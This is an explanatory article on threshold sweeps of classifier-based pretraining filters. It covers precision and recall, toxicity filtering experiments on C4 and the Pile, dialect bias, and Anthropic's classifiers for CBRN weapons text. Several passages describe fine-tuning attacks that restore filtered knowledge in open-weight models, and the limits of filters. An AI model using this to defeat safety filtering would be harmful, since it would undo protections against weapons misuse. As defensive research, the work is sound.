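# Threshold sweeps of classifier-based pretraining filters

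## What a threshold sweep measures

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of its training. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a short word or a fragment of one) in a corpus of web pages, books and papers. The corpus is often hundreds of billions of tokens long. The model learns facts about chemistry or the plots of novels because they help it predict the text. Before pretraining starts, a pretraining filter removes text from the corpus on a subject that the developer would rather the model did not know, such as the production of biological weapons.

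A classifier-based filter uses a classifier, a smaller program that needs much less compute, to score each document, commonly between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles text on the target subject. The filter then removes every document that scores above a fixed threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used this method at the AI company Anthropic to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adjusted the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. Ordinary data cleaning also uses score thresholds. One filter in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applies a threshold to each document's estimated likelihood of being English, which leaves 28.2% of the data.

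A threshold sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in the threshold. Each point on the resulting curve requires a new model trained from scratch, because a document's influence mixes with that of the other training data and cannot be removed from a finished model. Unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose knowledge, is a different intervention and usually a shallow one, so it cannot replace these runs.

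Threshold sweeps are expensive with large models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts one training run of its 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 15,600 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. The project paid for its pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. At that price, a sweep can include only a handful of points. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) covered a much wider range, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens, but its models had 521 million parameters, less than a tenth as many.

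### Precision, recall and residual content

No classifier separates the target subject perfectly from everything else, and the threshold determines which kind of mistake it makes more often. Precision is the share of removed text that belongs to the target subject. Recall is the share of target text that the filter removes. Residual content is the target text that the filter misses and the model therefore trains on.

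These quantities change with the threshold. For example, suppose a developer tries two thresholds on a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are on target.

| Invented example | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 9,400 | 40,000 |
| On target among them | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly removed | 1,400 | 30,200 |
| Residual content | 2,000 | 200 |
| Precision | 85% | 24.5% |
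| Recall | 80% | 98% |
| Share of the corpus removed | 0.94% | 4% |

The strict filter cuts residual content to a tenth, but it removes a further 30,600 documents to do so. Only 1,800 of these are on target, so it removes 16 harmless documents for each additional target document. How much this affects the model depends on where the harmless documents come from. Classifiers tend to err on neighbouring subjects. If the corpus held 60,000 documents of ordinary biology and nearly all of the 30,200 wrongly removed documents were among them, the strict filter would have deleted half of the ordinary biology. If the errors were instead spread evenly over the corpus, they would amount to about 3% of the off-target text and have little effect on the model.

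Precision falls as target documents become rarer. Suppose the same strict classifier still catches 98% of target documents and flags about 3% of everything else, but only 1,000 documents in a million are targets. Its precision drops from 24.5% to about 3%. Truly dangerous text is probably even rarer. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether models refuse risky biology questions, describes work on topics such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or engineering pandemic-capable ones as a tiny fraction of tens of millions of biomedical articles.

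Precision measured on a test set can overstate a filter's precision on the pretraining corpus if the test set has a larger share of on-target documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence flags a document, on labelled documents of which roughly a third were on target. It reached 98% recall at 44% precision. On the pretraining corpus, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents. If 1% of that corpus were on target, which is only a guess, precision there could be at most 12%.

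A high threshold produces the opposite kind of error. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) scored web documents for medical content and needed a very clean medical set for an additional training step. A threshold of 0.75 gave a precision of 0.94 at a recall of 0.51, so nearly everything above the threshold was medical, but about half of the medical text fell below it. Filtering at that threshold would have left all of that text in the corpus. The filter they used for pretraining was much more aggressive and removed 20% of the corpus's tokens.

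All these figures are somewhat uncertain because researchers estimate precision and recall on a sample, since nobody has labelled an entire pretraining corpus. Glarou and Jaggi had a language model label 50,000 documents and compared its labels with their own on 300. The labels agreed with an F1 of 0.89, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and 1 is perfect. A difference of a few points in recall between two filters may therefore be due to the labels as much as the filters.

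Counting residual content in whole documents also misses fragments of target content inside documents that any reasonable labeller would call off-target. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned some basic French although its training documents were in English, because some of them contained stray French phrases. A document filter with excellent recall can leave many such fragments behind.

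### The three curves

A threshold sweep measures the models trained on the filtered data, whereas precision and recall describe the filter. A sweep can yield three curves, each plotted against strictness, which is the share of documents or tokens that the filter removes.

Target knowledge is what the filter should keep out of the model. With a good filter, the target-knowledge curve drops steeply over the first few percent of text removed, then levels off near the score of blind guessing. The initial drop is steep because the highest-scoring documents are removed first, and they are the most likely to be on target. Removing text at random would give an almost flat curve, because losing 5% of the corpus would still leave about 95% of the target text. How much the remaining target text raises the curve has to be measured. In the invented example, the strict filter leaves 200 target documents,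 which could teach a model a lot or almost nothing, depending on how often the same facts recur in them and how much a model of that size learns from a single reading.

General ability is performance on everything the filter isn't meant to affect, and its curve should stay flat as far to the right as possible. When performance does fall, it is likely to fall first in neighbouring subjects, so an average over all subjects can hide the loss. Chen and colleagues tested harmless chemistry and biology separately for this reason. They report each result as a relative score, which is roughly the filtered model's performance as a fraction of the unfiltered model's. A good filter gives a relative score well below 1 on harmful questions and close to 1 on harmless ones.

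The last curve shows tamper resistance, the amount of fine-tuning on the removed subject needed to restore the target knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower text. Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. It should rise as the filter gets stricter, because the model retains less of the target knowledge and an attacker has more to restore.

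Researchers measure a filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning in two ways, and the results can't be converted into each other. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tune the filtered model on medical papers from the PubMed database and count the tokens needed for it to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model does without fine-tuning. They use the learning rate and schedule that get there fastest, which is the right choice because a poorly tuned attack makes any defence look stronger than it is. O'Brien and colleagues instead fix the size of the attack, at up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, and test the model's knowledge throughout. If the model hasn't matched the unfiltered model by the end, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the size of the attack needed.

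Published plots often omit strictness and show target knowledge against general ability, with one point per threshold. This works well for comparing two filters, since the better one loses less general ability for the same loss of target knowledge. It does not show how much text the filter removed at each threshold.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The difference between two points on a curve measures the threshold's effect only if nothing else caused it. The amount of training is the most obvious thing to hold constant, because a strict filter leaves a smaller corpus and a model trained on less text would be worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, which took the filtered models slightly more than one pass through their smaller corpora. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, so that it had as many examples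 as the unfiltered one.

With both solutions, the choice of replacement text affects the results. A model learns less from repeated pages than from fresh ones. Fresh pages drawn at random from the web will contain less science than the papers a biothreat filter removes, so the model may learn less harmless biology, in addition to what it loses through the filter's mistakes. If the replacement text is better than the removed text, general ability can improve. O'Brien and colleagues addressed the replacement problem in annealing, a short last phase of pretraining on selected, more specialised text. In one set-up, they filled the gaps with documents that the blocklist had flagged but a more accurate classifier had cleared, which kept the proportion of scientific text about the same.

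Architecture, model size and the number of training steps also have to match, because the result of a comparison at one size can reverse at another. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested filters for quality rather than for dangerous subjects, and found that a model trained on the unfiltered pool did better than models trained on filtered data, but only when both the model and the number of training steps were large enough.

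Chance is harder to control. A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce slightly different models. Running several seeds per threshold would measure this variation, but each seed requires another pretraining run. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained with a single seed and repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. When each point on a curve comes from a single run, a small dip between neighbouring points is weak evidence that the threshold had an effect.

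The raw threshold is also a poor measure of strictness for the horizontal axis, because classifiers spread their scores differently. With the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the annealing documents, and a threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5%. Those settings are almost half the scale apart on a plot of raw thresholds, but the shares of documents they remove differ by only about three percentage points. Chen and colleagues settled on a threshold of 0.939, which could be looser or stricter than either because it belongs to another classifier. Rathi and Radford avoid this problem by choosing thresholds according to the share of tokens removed. When they compare classifiers of different quality, they set each one to remove exactly 20% of tokens.

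The share of documents removed can understate how much text a filter removes. If the target documents are long scientific papers, 5% of the documents may hold well over 5% of the tokens. The share also depends on the corpus. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the annealing documents but 0.94% of the main pretraining documents, where scientific papers made up a smaller part of the mixture. Removing 5% of documents can therefore be strict for one corpus and lenient for another, depending on how much target text each contains.

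### Tests of what a model knows

The usual test of target knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Experts wrote its questions to be close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous themselves. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25% on average. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the common test of general ability, with multiple-choice questions on 57 topics from law to physics. Its biology questions also test knowledge of subjects close to the target.

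In a multiple-choice evaluation, the prompt contains the question and all the choices, and the model picks one. The model can use elimination or guesswork, and some WMDP questions can be answered from the choices alone. A cloze evaluation prevents this by scoring each possible answer separately, using the probability the model assigns to that text after the question, without ever showing the model the list of choices.

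Small models often score near chance on either kind of test, with or without a filter. Rathi and Radford found their smaller unfiltered models too weak on multiple-choice questions to reveal whether filtering had done anything. Researchers then turn to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it), summed over the N tokens of the text.

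A higher loss on medical papers means that the model assigns their text a lower probability. Loss changes gradually, so it can reflect a little medical learning well before that learning changes any answer from wrong to right. Glarou and Jaggi also compute loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which brings it closer to a test of knowledge. Loss is still a proxy for knowledge, since a model can get better at predicting the style of medical papers without learning much medicine.

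It is hard to judge whether a rise in loss of, say, 0.2 is a lot. Rathi and Radford therefore convert loss into compute, the amount of calculation spent on training. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot the loss of each on the target subject against its compute. From that plot they estimate the compute C_u with which an unfiltered model would match the loss of a filtered model trained with compute C_f. The compute slowdown is C_f / C_u. If a filtered model trained with 100 units of compute knows only as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1 unit, the slowdown is 100. (The formula in their appendix has the ratio the other way up, and the multiples they quote are its inverse.)

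Large slowdowns can come from modest changes in loss. Where the unfiltered models follow a power law, with loss proportional to C^(−α), the slowdown works out as

slowdown = (L_f / L_u)^(1/α),

where L_f is the filtered model's loss and L_u the loss of an unfiltered model with the same compute. With an exponent α of 0.05, chosen only for illustration, a loss 10% higher gives a slowdown of about 7, and a loss 50% higher gives one of about 3,300. A slowdown in the thousands is a real effect, but it does not mean that the model knows thousands of times less.

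### Why researchers use proxy subjects

None of these experiments tests whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Rathi and Radford did not have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, even without a filter, so they filtered medical text instead. Medicine is a suitable proxy because fairly small models can learn a measurable amount of it, established exams exist, and biology is close enough to show whether the filter also removes related knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi used the same setup. A direct test of tamper resistance would also require fine-tuning on dangerous text, and collecting that text would itself create a hazard. Even with a harmless proxy, O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filters had removed.

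Medical text is an imperfect substitute for weapons text in threshold sweeps, in large part because it is much more common. A filter targeting medical text can remove 20% of an educational web corpus. Weapons text is scarce, so precision will fall much sooner as the threshold is lowered, and the same number of missed documents will make up a larger share of the target text. WMDP is closer to the real subject, but it tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that actual misuse may also require skills it doesn't test, such as working with images or operating software tools.

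## Removing toxic web text at several thresholds

Two early threshold sweeps, from 2021 and 2023, dealt with toxic language such as insults, threats, slurs and obscenity. Models trained on web pages sometimes produced such language even after harmless prompts, and removing it from the training data was an obvious remedy. Both sweeps scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective's definition of toxic text is text that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The score estimates the probability that a reader would call the text toxic, so a document at 0.9 is more likely to be seen as toxic than one at 0.5, but is not necessarily more severe.

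Language models learn both to produce abuse and to recognise it from the same toxic text. Developers want to prevent models from producing abuse but keep their ability to recognise it, because comment moderation is a common use for them.

### Three strict thresholds on C4

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each of four versions of C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. One version was complete, and the other three excluded documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. All four models trained for 300,000 steps, even though the filtered versions contained less text.

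These thresholds are very low. Welbl and colleagues give 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended range for moderating comments. C4's creators had also removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities and slurs, and only 0.6% of the remaining documents scored 0.5 or higher. These documents make up at most 4% of what the loosest filter removed and less than 1% of what the strictest one did. If Perspective's scores are roughly right, most of the removed text was harmless.

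| Threshold | Documents removed | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

The output columns use RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings from the web. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and the columns show the share of openings with at least one continuation whose toxicity score was above 0.5. The loss columns cover C4 documents with toxicity scores below 0.1 and those with scores of 0.5 or higher. LAMBADA tests general ability by having the model predict the last word of a passage, which requires context from the whole passage.

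Removing the first 15% of documents lowered the toxicity figure for toxic prompts by 24 points, and removing a further 63% of the corpus lowered it by only 22 more. Loss on the most toxic text also rose most at the first threshold, by 0.54, and then by 0.36 over the next two. LAMBADA accuracy, a measure of general ability, fell mostly at the later thresholds. It lost 1.6 points at the first and another 13.6 by the last. A developer choosing among these three thresholds would need a strong reason to go below 0.2.

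The output rates look high because each prompt gets 25 attempts. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 87% would mean a 7.8% chance of toxicity in any single continuation, since 1 − (1 − 0.078)^25 ≈ 0.87, and a rate of 41% would mean a 2.1% chance. The strictest filter would then have cut the risk per continuation by almost three quarters, although the rate in the table only halves. This conversion is rough because real prompts differ in risk.

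One result runs against the trend. When the models wrote without a prompt, the rate of toxic output fell from 16% to 9%, rose to 11% at the threshold of 0.1, then fell to 4%. Welbl and colleagues repeated the measurement with longer continuations and found the same rise, this time from 3% to 8%, so the cause is probably in the trained models rather than in the sampling of their text. The rise could still be due to chance, because there was only one training run per threshold.

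With the strictest filter, the model's loss on C4 roughly matched that of an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters (417 million), and its LAMBADA accuracy was 7 points below that smaller model's. Human raters still judged the text of all the filtered models about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's text. Ratings of short passages evidently don't reveal the loss of ability that the other two tests measured.

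Checking the model's output reduced toxicity more than any of the training filters did. Welbl and colleagues let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, scored them with a second classifier, and kept the first with a very low score or, failing that, the lowest-scoring one. That brought toxic output down to 31% after toxic prompts and 5% after harmless ones. Adding the strictest training filter lowered these figures to 8% and 1%. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the success of output checking is a strong argument against filtering out 78% of the corpus. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can leave out the check.

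Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the output, so the improvement could have been partly an artefact. Welbl and colleagues therefore had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. The ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity, but also showed that high Perspective scores became less reliable as the interventions grew stronger. Under strong interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic seemed harmless to the raters.

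### Five looser thresholds on C4 and the Pile

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested thresholds closer to normal practice in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023, formally published in 2024). They removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 from two corpora and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version. The corpora were C4, this time including the pages with listed obscenities, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as web pages, books, research papers and computer code. Every model trained for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so a stricter filter reduced the variety of the text but not the amount of training.

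The results for C4 were as follows. The last three columns give percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Threshold | Data removed | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, all tests | Recognition of toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
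| 0.9 | 5.1% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 39.2% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The "all tests" column averages the two kinds of prompt with a third, which mentions a gender, race or religion. The rate of toxic output after this third kind was already low at 3.9%, and it fell to 1.2%.

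Removing the highest-scoring 2.3% of the data barely changed toxic output, and the curve showed no sign of levelling off by the time 39% was removed. A good filter would be expected to produce a steep drop and then a plateau. The likely reason for the difference is that toxicity is a manner of writing found in forum posts, fiction and song lyrics, so documents with middling scores still contain a good deal of it. The prompts also supply some of the toxicity.

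Filtering the Pile reduced toxic output less than filtering C4 equally strictly. The five thresholds removed 0.9%, 2.6%, 9.2%, 19.3% and 39.9% of the Pile, and toxic output over all tests fell by 1.9%, 9.2%, 18.1%, 26.7% and 31.1%. With about 40% of the data removed, the reduction was 52% on C4 and 31% on the Pile. After toxic prompts, the Pile models did not improve steadily. Their rate of toxic output fell from 88.9% to 80.4% at the threshold of 0.9, then rose to 83.3% at the next two thresholds.

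Longpre and colleagues also tested the blocklist of obscene words that C4's creators had used. On C4, the blocklist removed 21.4% of the data and cut toxic output by 25.6%. The Perspective classifier removed 14.2% of the data and cut toxic output by 23.8%, a similar reduction for about a third less text removed.

The raw thresholds of the two sweeps are not comparable, although both used the same classifier and nominally the same corpus. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24.2% of Longpre and colleagues' copy of C4, but only 0.6% of documents in Welbl and colleagues' copy scored that high. The obscenity list probably explains much of the difference, since it had already removed many of the highest-scoring pages from the second copy. High-scoring C4 documents are also about 2.5 times as long as average, which would explain some of the difference if the 24.2% is a share of text rather than of documents.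 Jigsaw may also have changed Perspective between the two experiments.

The results are much closer when the filters removed similar shares of the text. With 39% removed, Longpre and colleagues' model gave toxic output for 55% of toxic prompts and 20% of harmless ones. With 43% removed, Welbl and colleagues' model did so for 56% and 20%, although the two teams' thresholds were 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The results agree less closely at 14% to 15% removed, where the rates for toxic prompts were 71% and 63%. The two teams sampled text from their models differently, so some of the agreement may be luck.

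### Losing the ability to recognise toxic text

To test how well the models recognised toxic text, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each one for 10,000 steps on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then tested it on new examples. They used four test sets covering offensive stereotypes, subtle hostility towards minorities, and hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

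Toxicity recognition got worse at every step of both sweeps. On C4, the average score fell from 88.9% to 84.3% at the strictest threshold. On the Pile, the relative declines were 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.6% and 2.7%. Fine-tuning on labelled examples for 10,000 steps did not eliminate the difference, which suggests that models learn something about toxicity from toxic pretraining text that this fine-tuning does not fully replace.

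These are small changes from single runs. The paper provides a rough measure of the noise because it reports two different sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters. The two sets differ by up to 1.9 points on individual test sets, but their averages differ by only about 0.1. A change of a point or two on a single test set is therefore weak evidence. The average is more reliable, and it was lower for all ten models with a classifier-based toxicity filter than for their unfiltered counterpart.

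The sharp decline at the strictest C4 threshold deserves more caution. Nearly all of it comes from the two sets of adversarial hate speech. On the harder set, the score dropped from 81.9% at a threshold of 0.5 to 75.6% at 0.3, whereas the Pile model with the same share of data removed scored 81.3%. The drop could be a real threshold effect in C4 or the result of an unlucky run.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss with a different method. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on the internal activations of their language model. Its F1 score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the one trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.05. This matters for methods in which a model checks its own output, because filtering weakens the model's ability to detect toxicity as well as its tendency to produce it.

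Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should keep toxic text in pretraining so that models can recognize toxicity, and curb toxic output afterwards by other means, such as training the model to follow instructions. Their results don't establish whether this approach is better, because they didn't train any of their models to refuse or to steer away from abuse, as later researchers did. The results do show that filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity.

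### Why a quality filter can help where a toxicity filter hurts

Question answering also declined as the toxicity filter grew stricter, even though it has little to do with abuse. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one set of questions and tested them on about thirty datasets. At the strictest threshold, scores fell by 2.7% on average. They fell by 4.4% on questions drawn from the web and 3.8% on those with Wikipedia text, but only 0.3% on academic questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the overall decline might simply reflect the smaller corpus.

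Their sweep of a quality filter makes that explanation doubtful. The filter used a classifier that Google had developed for earlier language models, which scores web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Scores run from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality), and the filter removes pages that score above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 removed 9.4%, 16.1%, 26.7% and 54.4% of C4. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, question answering improved by 2.5%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 0.7% respectively, so the model was slightly better even after losing more than half the corpus.

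Longpre and colleagues also tested inverse filters, which remove the text that an ordinary filter would remove last. The results below compare them with the two ordinary filters that removed about a quarter of C4, again as percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| What the filter removed | Data removed | Question answering | Recognition of toxic text | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic text (above 0.5) | 24.2% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
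| Lowest-quality text (above 0.9) | 26.7% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Highest-quality text (below 0.5) | 26.7% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Least toxic text (below 0.06) | 7.8% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

The two quality filters removed the same amount of data but had opposite effects on question-answering performance, so what a filter removes must matter as well as how much. This is partly because the number of training steps is fixed, so removing a page means the model trains more on the remaining pages. Removal helps if the page was less instructive than average, as most advertisements and repetitive or garbled pages are, and hurts if it was more instructive.

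Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher average quality scores than documents with low ones. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, and also high predicted quality. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, well-written text along with the abuse. The same correlation may explain why the inverse toxicity filter, which removed the least toxic 7.8% of pages, improved question answering. Those pages probably include much formulaic commercial text, though Longpre and colleagues did not test this.

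This may also be why LAMBADA accuracy fell so far in the earlier sweep. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and pages with stories and dialogue are unlikely to score below 0.05 for toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, which allows a comparison with the toxicity filter when both remove about the same amount of data. Removing code and mathematics, 19.1% of the data, raised recognition of toxic text by 0.2% and toxic output by 0.6%. The toxicity filter at a threshold of 0.5 removed 19.3% and lowered recognition by 1.6% and toxic output by 26.7%. Removing books, only 6.9% of the data, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%, toxic output by 6.2% and recognition of toxic text by 1.3%.

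Toxic output rose both when the filter removed the worst pages and when it removed the best, which instructiveness does not fully explain. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't account for this pattern. Part of the rise may be noise, because it depends heavily on rare toxic responses to prompts about gender, race and religion. The 11.1% rise would be only about 6% if measured against the paper's other set of results for unfiltered C4. The gains in question answering may not carry over to larger models and longer training, given the reversal that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found.

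A filter can also work without a toxicity classifier. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) took the opening of each document, appended a hostile statement such as a racist claim, and used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to compute how likely the statement was as a continuation. A high likelihood suggests that the document expresses similar views. They removed documents for which any of four such statements had a log-likelihood above −4.0, which came to 3.7% of the corpus. Human evaluators read some of the documents proposed for removal and rated 9.4% of those harmful and 83.2% harmless, which is poor precision.

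Together with a blocklist, this filter lowered the average maximum toxicity of a 355-million-parameter model's output from 0.93 to 0.78, and LAMBADA accuracy stayed close to the unfiltered model's 68%. With the blocklist alone, toxicity was 0.88 and accuracy was 62%. Oddly, removing more text restored more than five points of accuracy. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign of a better corpus, but it could also be variation between training runs. They tried only one cutoff, so the experiment doesn't show how the results change with the threshold.

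### Text by and about minority groups

Perspective mistakenly gives high toxicity scores to some kinds of harmless text more often than others. Welbl and colleagues found that tweets in African-American English scored 0.36 on average, while tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English scored 0.26. The shares scoring above 0.5 were 27.9% and 15.4%, respectively. All three of their training thresholds were below both averages, so filtering would be especially likely to remove web pages in African-American English, which made up only about 0.07% of C4's documents to begin with.

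Even without a filter, loss was higher on tweets in African-American English, at 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. Filtering also created a gap between Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors. Loss on the two sets was practically equal in the unfiltered model, at 3.412 and 3.414, but rose more for the sentences about women after filtering. Of the four ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

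The generated text shows some of the same bias. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the unfiltered model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model trained at the strictest threshold. As real abuse becomes rarer in the output, harmless sentences that Perspective misclassifies make up more of what it flags. A developer who kept lowering the threshold to remove the last flagged outputs would increasingly remove mentions of gay people.

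Loss can also hide this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove it for filters that check finished text. If such a filter accepts every document with at least some small probability ε, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by no more than

−(1/n) × ln ε.

If ε is one in a hundred million and a document has 500 tokens, the limit is about 0.04, so a filter could reject almost every text about female actors and barely change the measured loss. The proof does not directly cover pretraining filters, but Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution with them, since a small gap in loss does not show that a filter is fair, even though a large gap is evidence of bias.

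In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same effect with methods that intervene after pretraining. They measured GPT-2's perplexity (the exponential of loss) on tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, which keeps the content constant. One method, which steers the model's internal activations away from toxicity during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority identity. These are increases in loss of about 0.74 and 1.46.

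Another of their methods, a form of steering, has an adjustable strength, so its results resemble a threshold sweep. With the strength at zero, perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English. At the highest strength, an extreme setting, it was almost 400 times as high. No pretraining filter in these experiments had a comparable effect, but the proposed cause applies to filters too. Xu and colleagues point out that annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mislabel it as toxic, and that much real abuse mentions the groups it attacks. A classifier trained on such labels learns to associate the dialect and the group names with toxicity.

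How unevenly a filter removes text about different groups depends on the classifier and its threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of real people that each removed, but trained no models. At a very loose setting, Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in every group they compared, so the rates for men and women were almost the same. A different toxicity classifier removed 0.3% of the mentions of men but 0.9% of those of Western women and 0.7% of those of women from formerly colonised countries or minorities. A quality filter had the opposite bias and removed far more text, including 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

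## Anthropic's sweep of a filter for weapons-related text

Instructions for making weapons are rarer than toxic language and probably concentrated in technical documents. Removing them should therefore reduce a model's general ability less than removing toxic language does, if the classifier can distinguish them from ordinary chemistry and biology. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They built several classifiers, compared them on a small test set, and pretrained models from scratch on text filtered at a range of thresholds.

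### The classifiers

Chen and colleagues count six classification methods, which they list under five headings with some variants.

| Method | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text rates the document | A small model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier, two versions | A language model reads a written definition of harmful content and flags documents that fit it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
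| Holdout loss, two versions | Two language models predict the document, and the score depends on the gap between them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | A simple statistical model weighs the document's word pairs | Orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
| Named-entity matching | A text search measures how densely the document uses names from a list of harmful CBRN terms | Cheapest of all |

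The second prompted version used a constitution (a set of rules in ordinary language about what counts as harmful) that focused on a different aspect of CBRN weapons. Named-entity matching is a blocklist that scores the density of the listed names, so a single mention in a long document may not be enough to flag it.

Holdout loss is the least obvious method. It needs a "canary" model that specialises in harmful CBRN text. The classifier flags a document if the canary predicts it much better than an ordinary base model does:

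score = loss of the base model − loss of the canary model

If the base model has a loss of 2.8 on a document and the canary has a loss of 2.3, the score is 0.5, which means the canary gave each token a probability about 1.65 times as high on average. A court judgment might have an equally high loss under the base model, but its loss under the canary would be about the same, so its score would be close to zero. Chen and colleagues made one canary by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents. They made the other by putting harmful documents into the prompt of a helpful-only model, meaning one without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

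### A test set written by a language model

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they generated some. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as the harmless documents, and a helpful-only version's answers to WMDP questions as the harmful ones. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. They left named-entity matching out of the comparison because its list covers only some kinds of harm.

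Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so Anthropic scanned the corpus with the small fine-tuned classifier, which was far cheaper and almost as accurate on the test set.

These F1 scores are a poor guide to performance on real web pages. Each test document is a model's answer to a single exam question, whereas a real document might discuss an arms treaty for ten pages and describe a production method in one paragraph. Precision would also be lower on the corpus, where harmful documents are much rarer. If half of the test documents were harmful and the fine-tuned classifier had a precision and recall of 0.94 each, it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on a corpus where 1% of documents are harmful, its precision would be about 14%.

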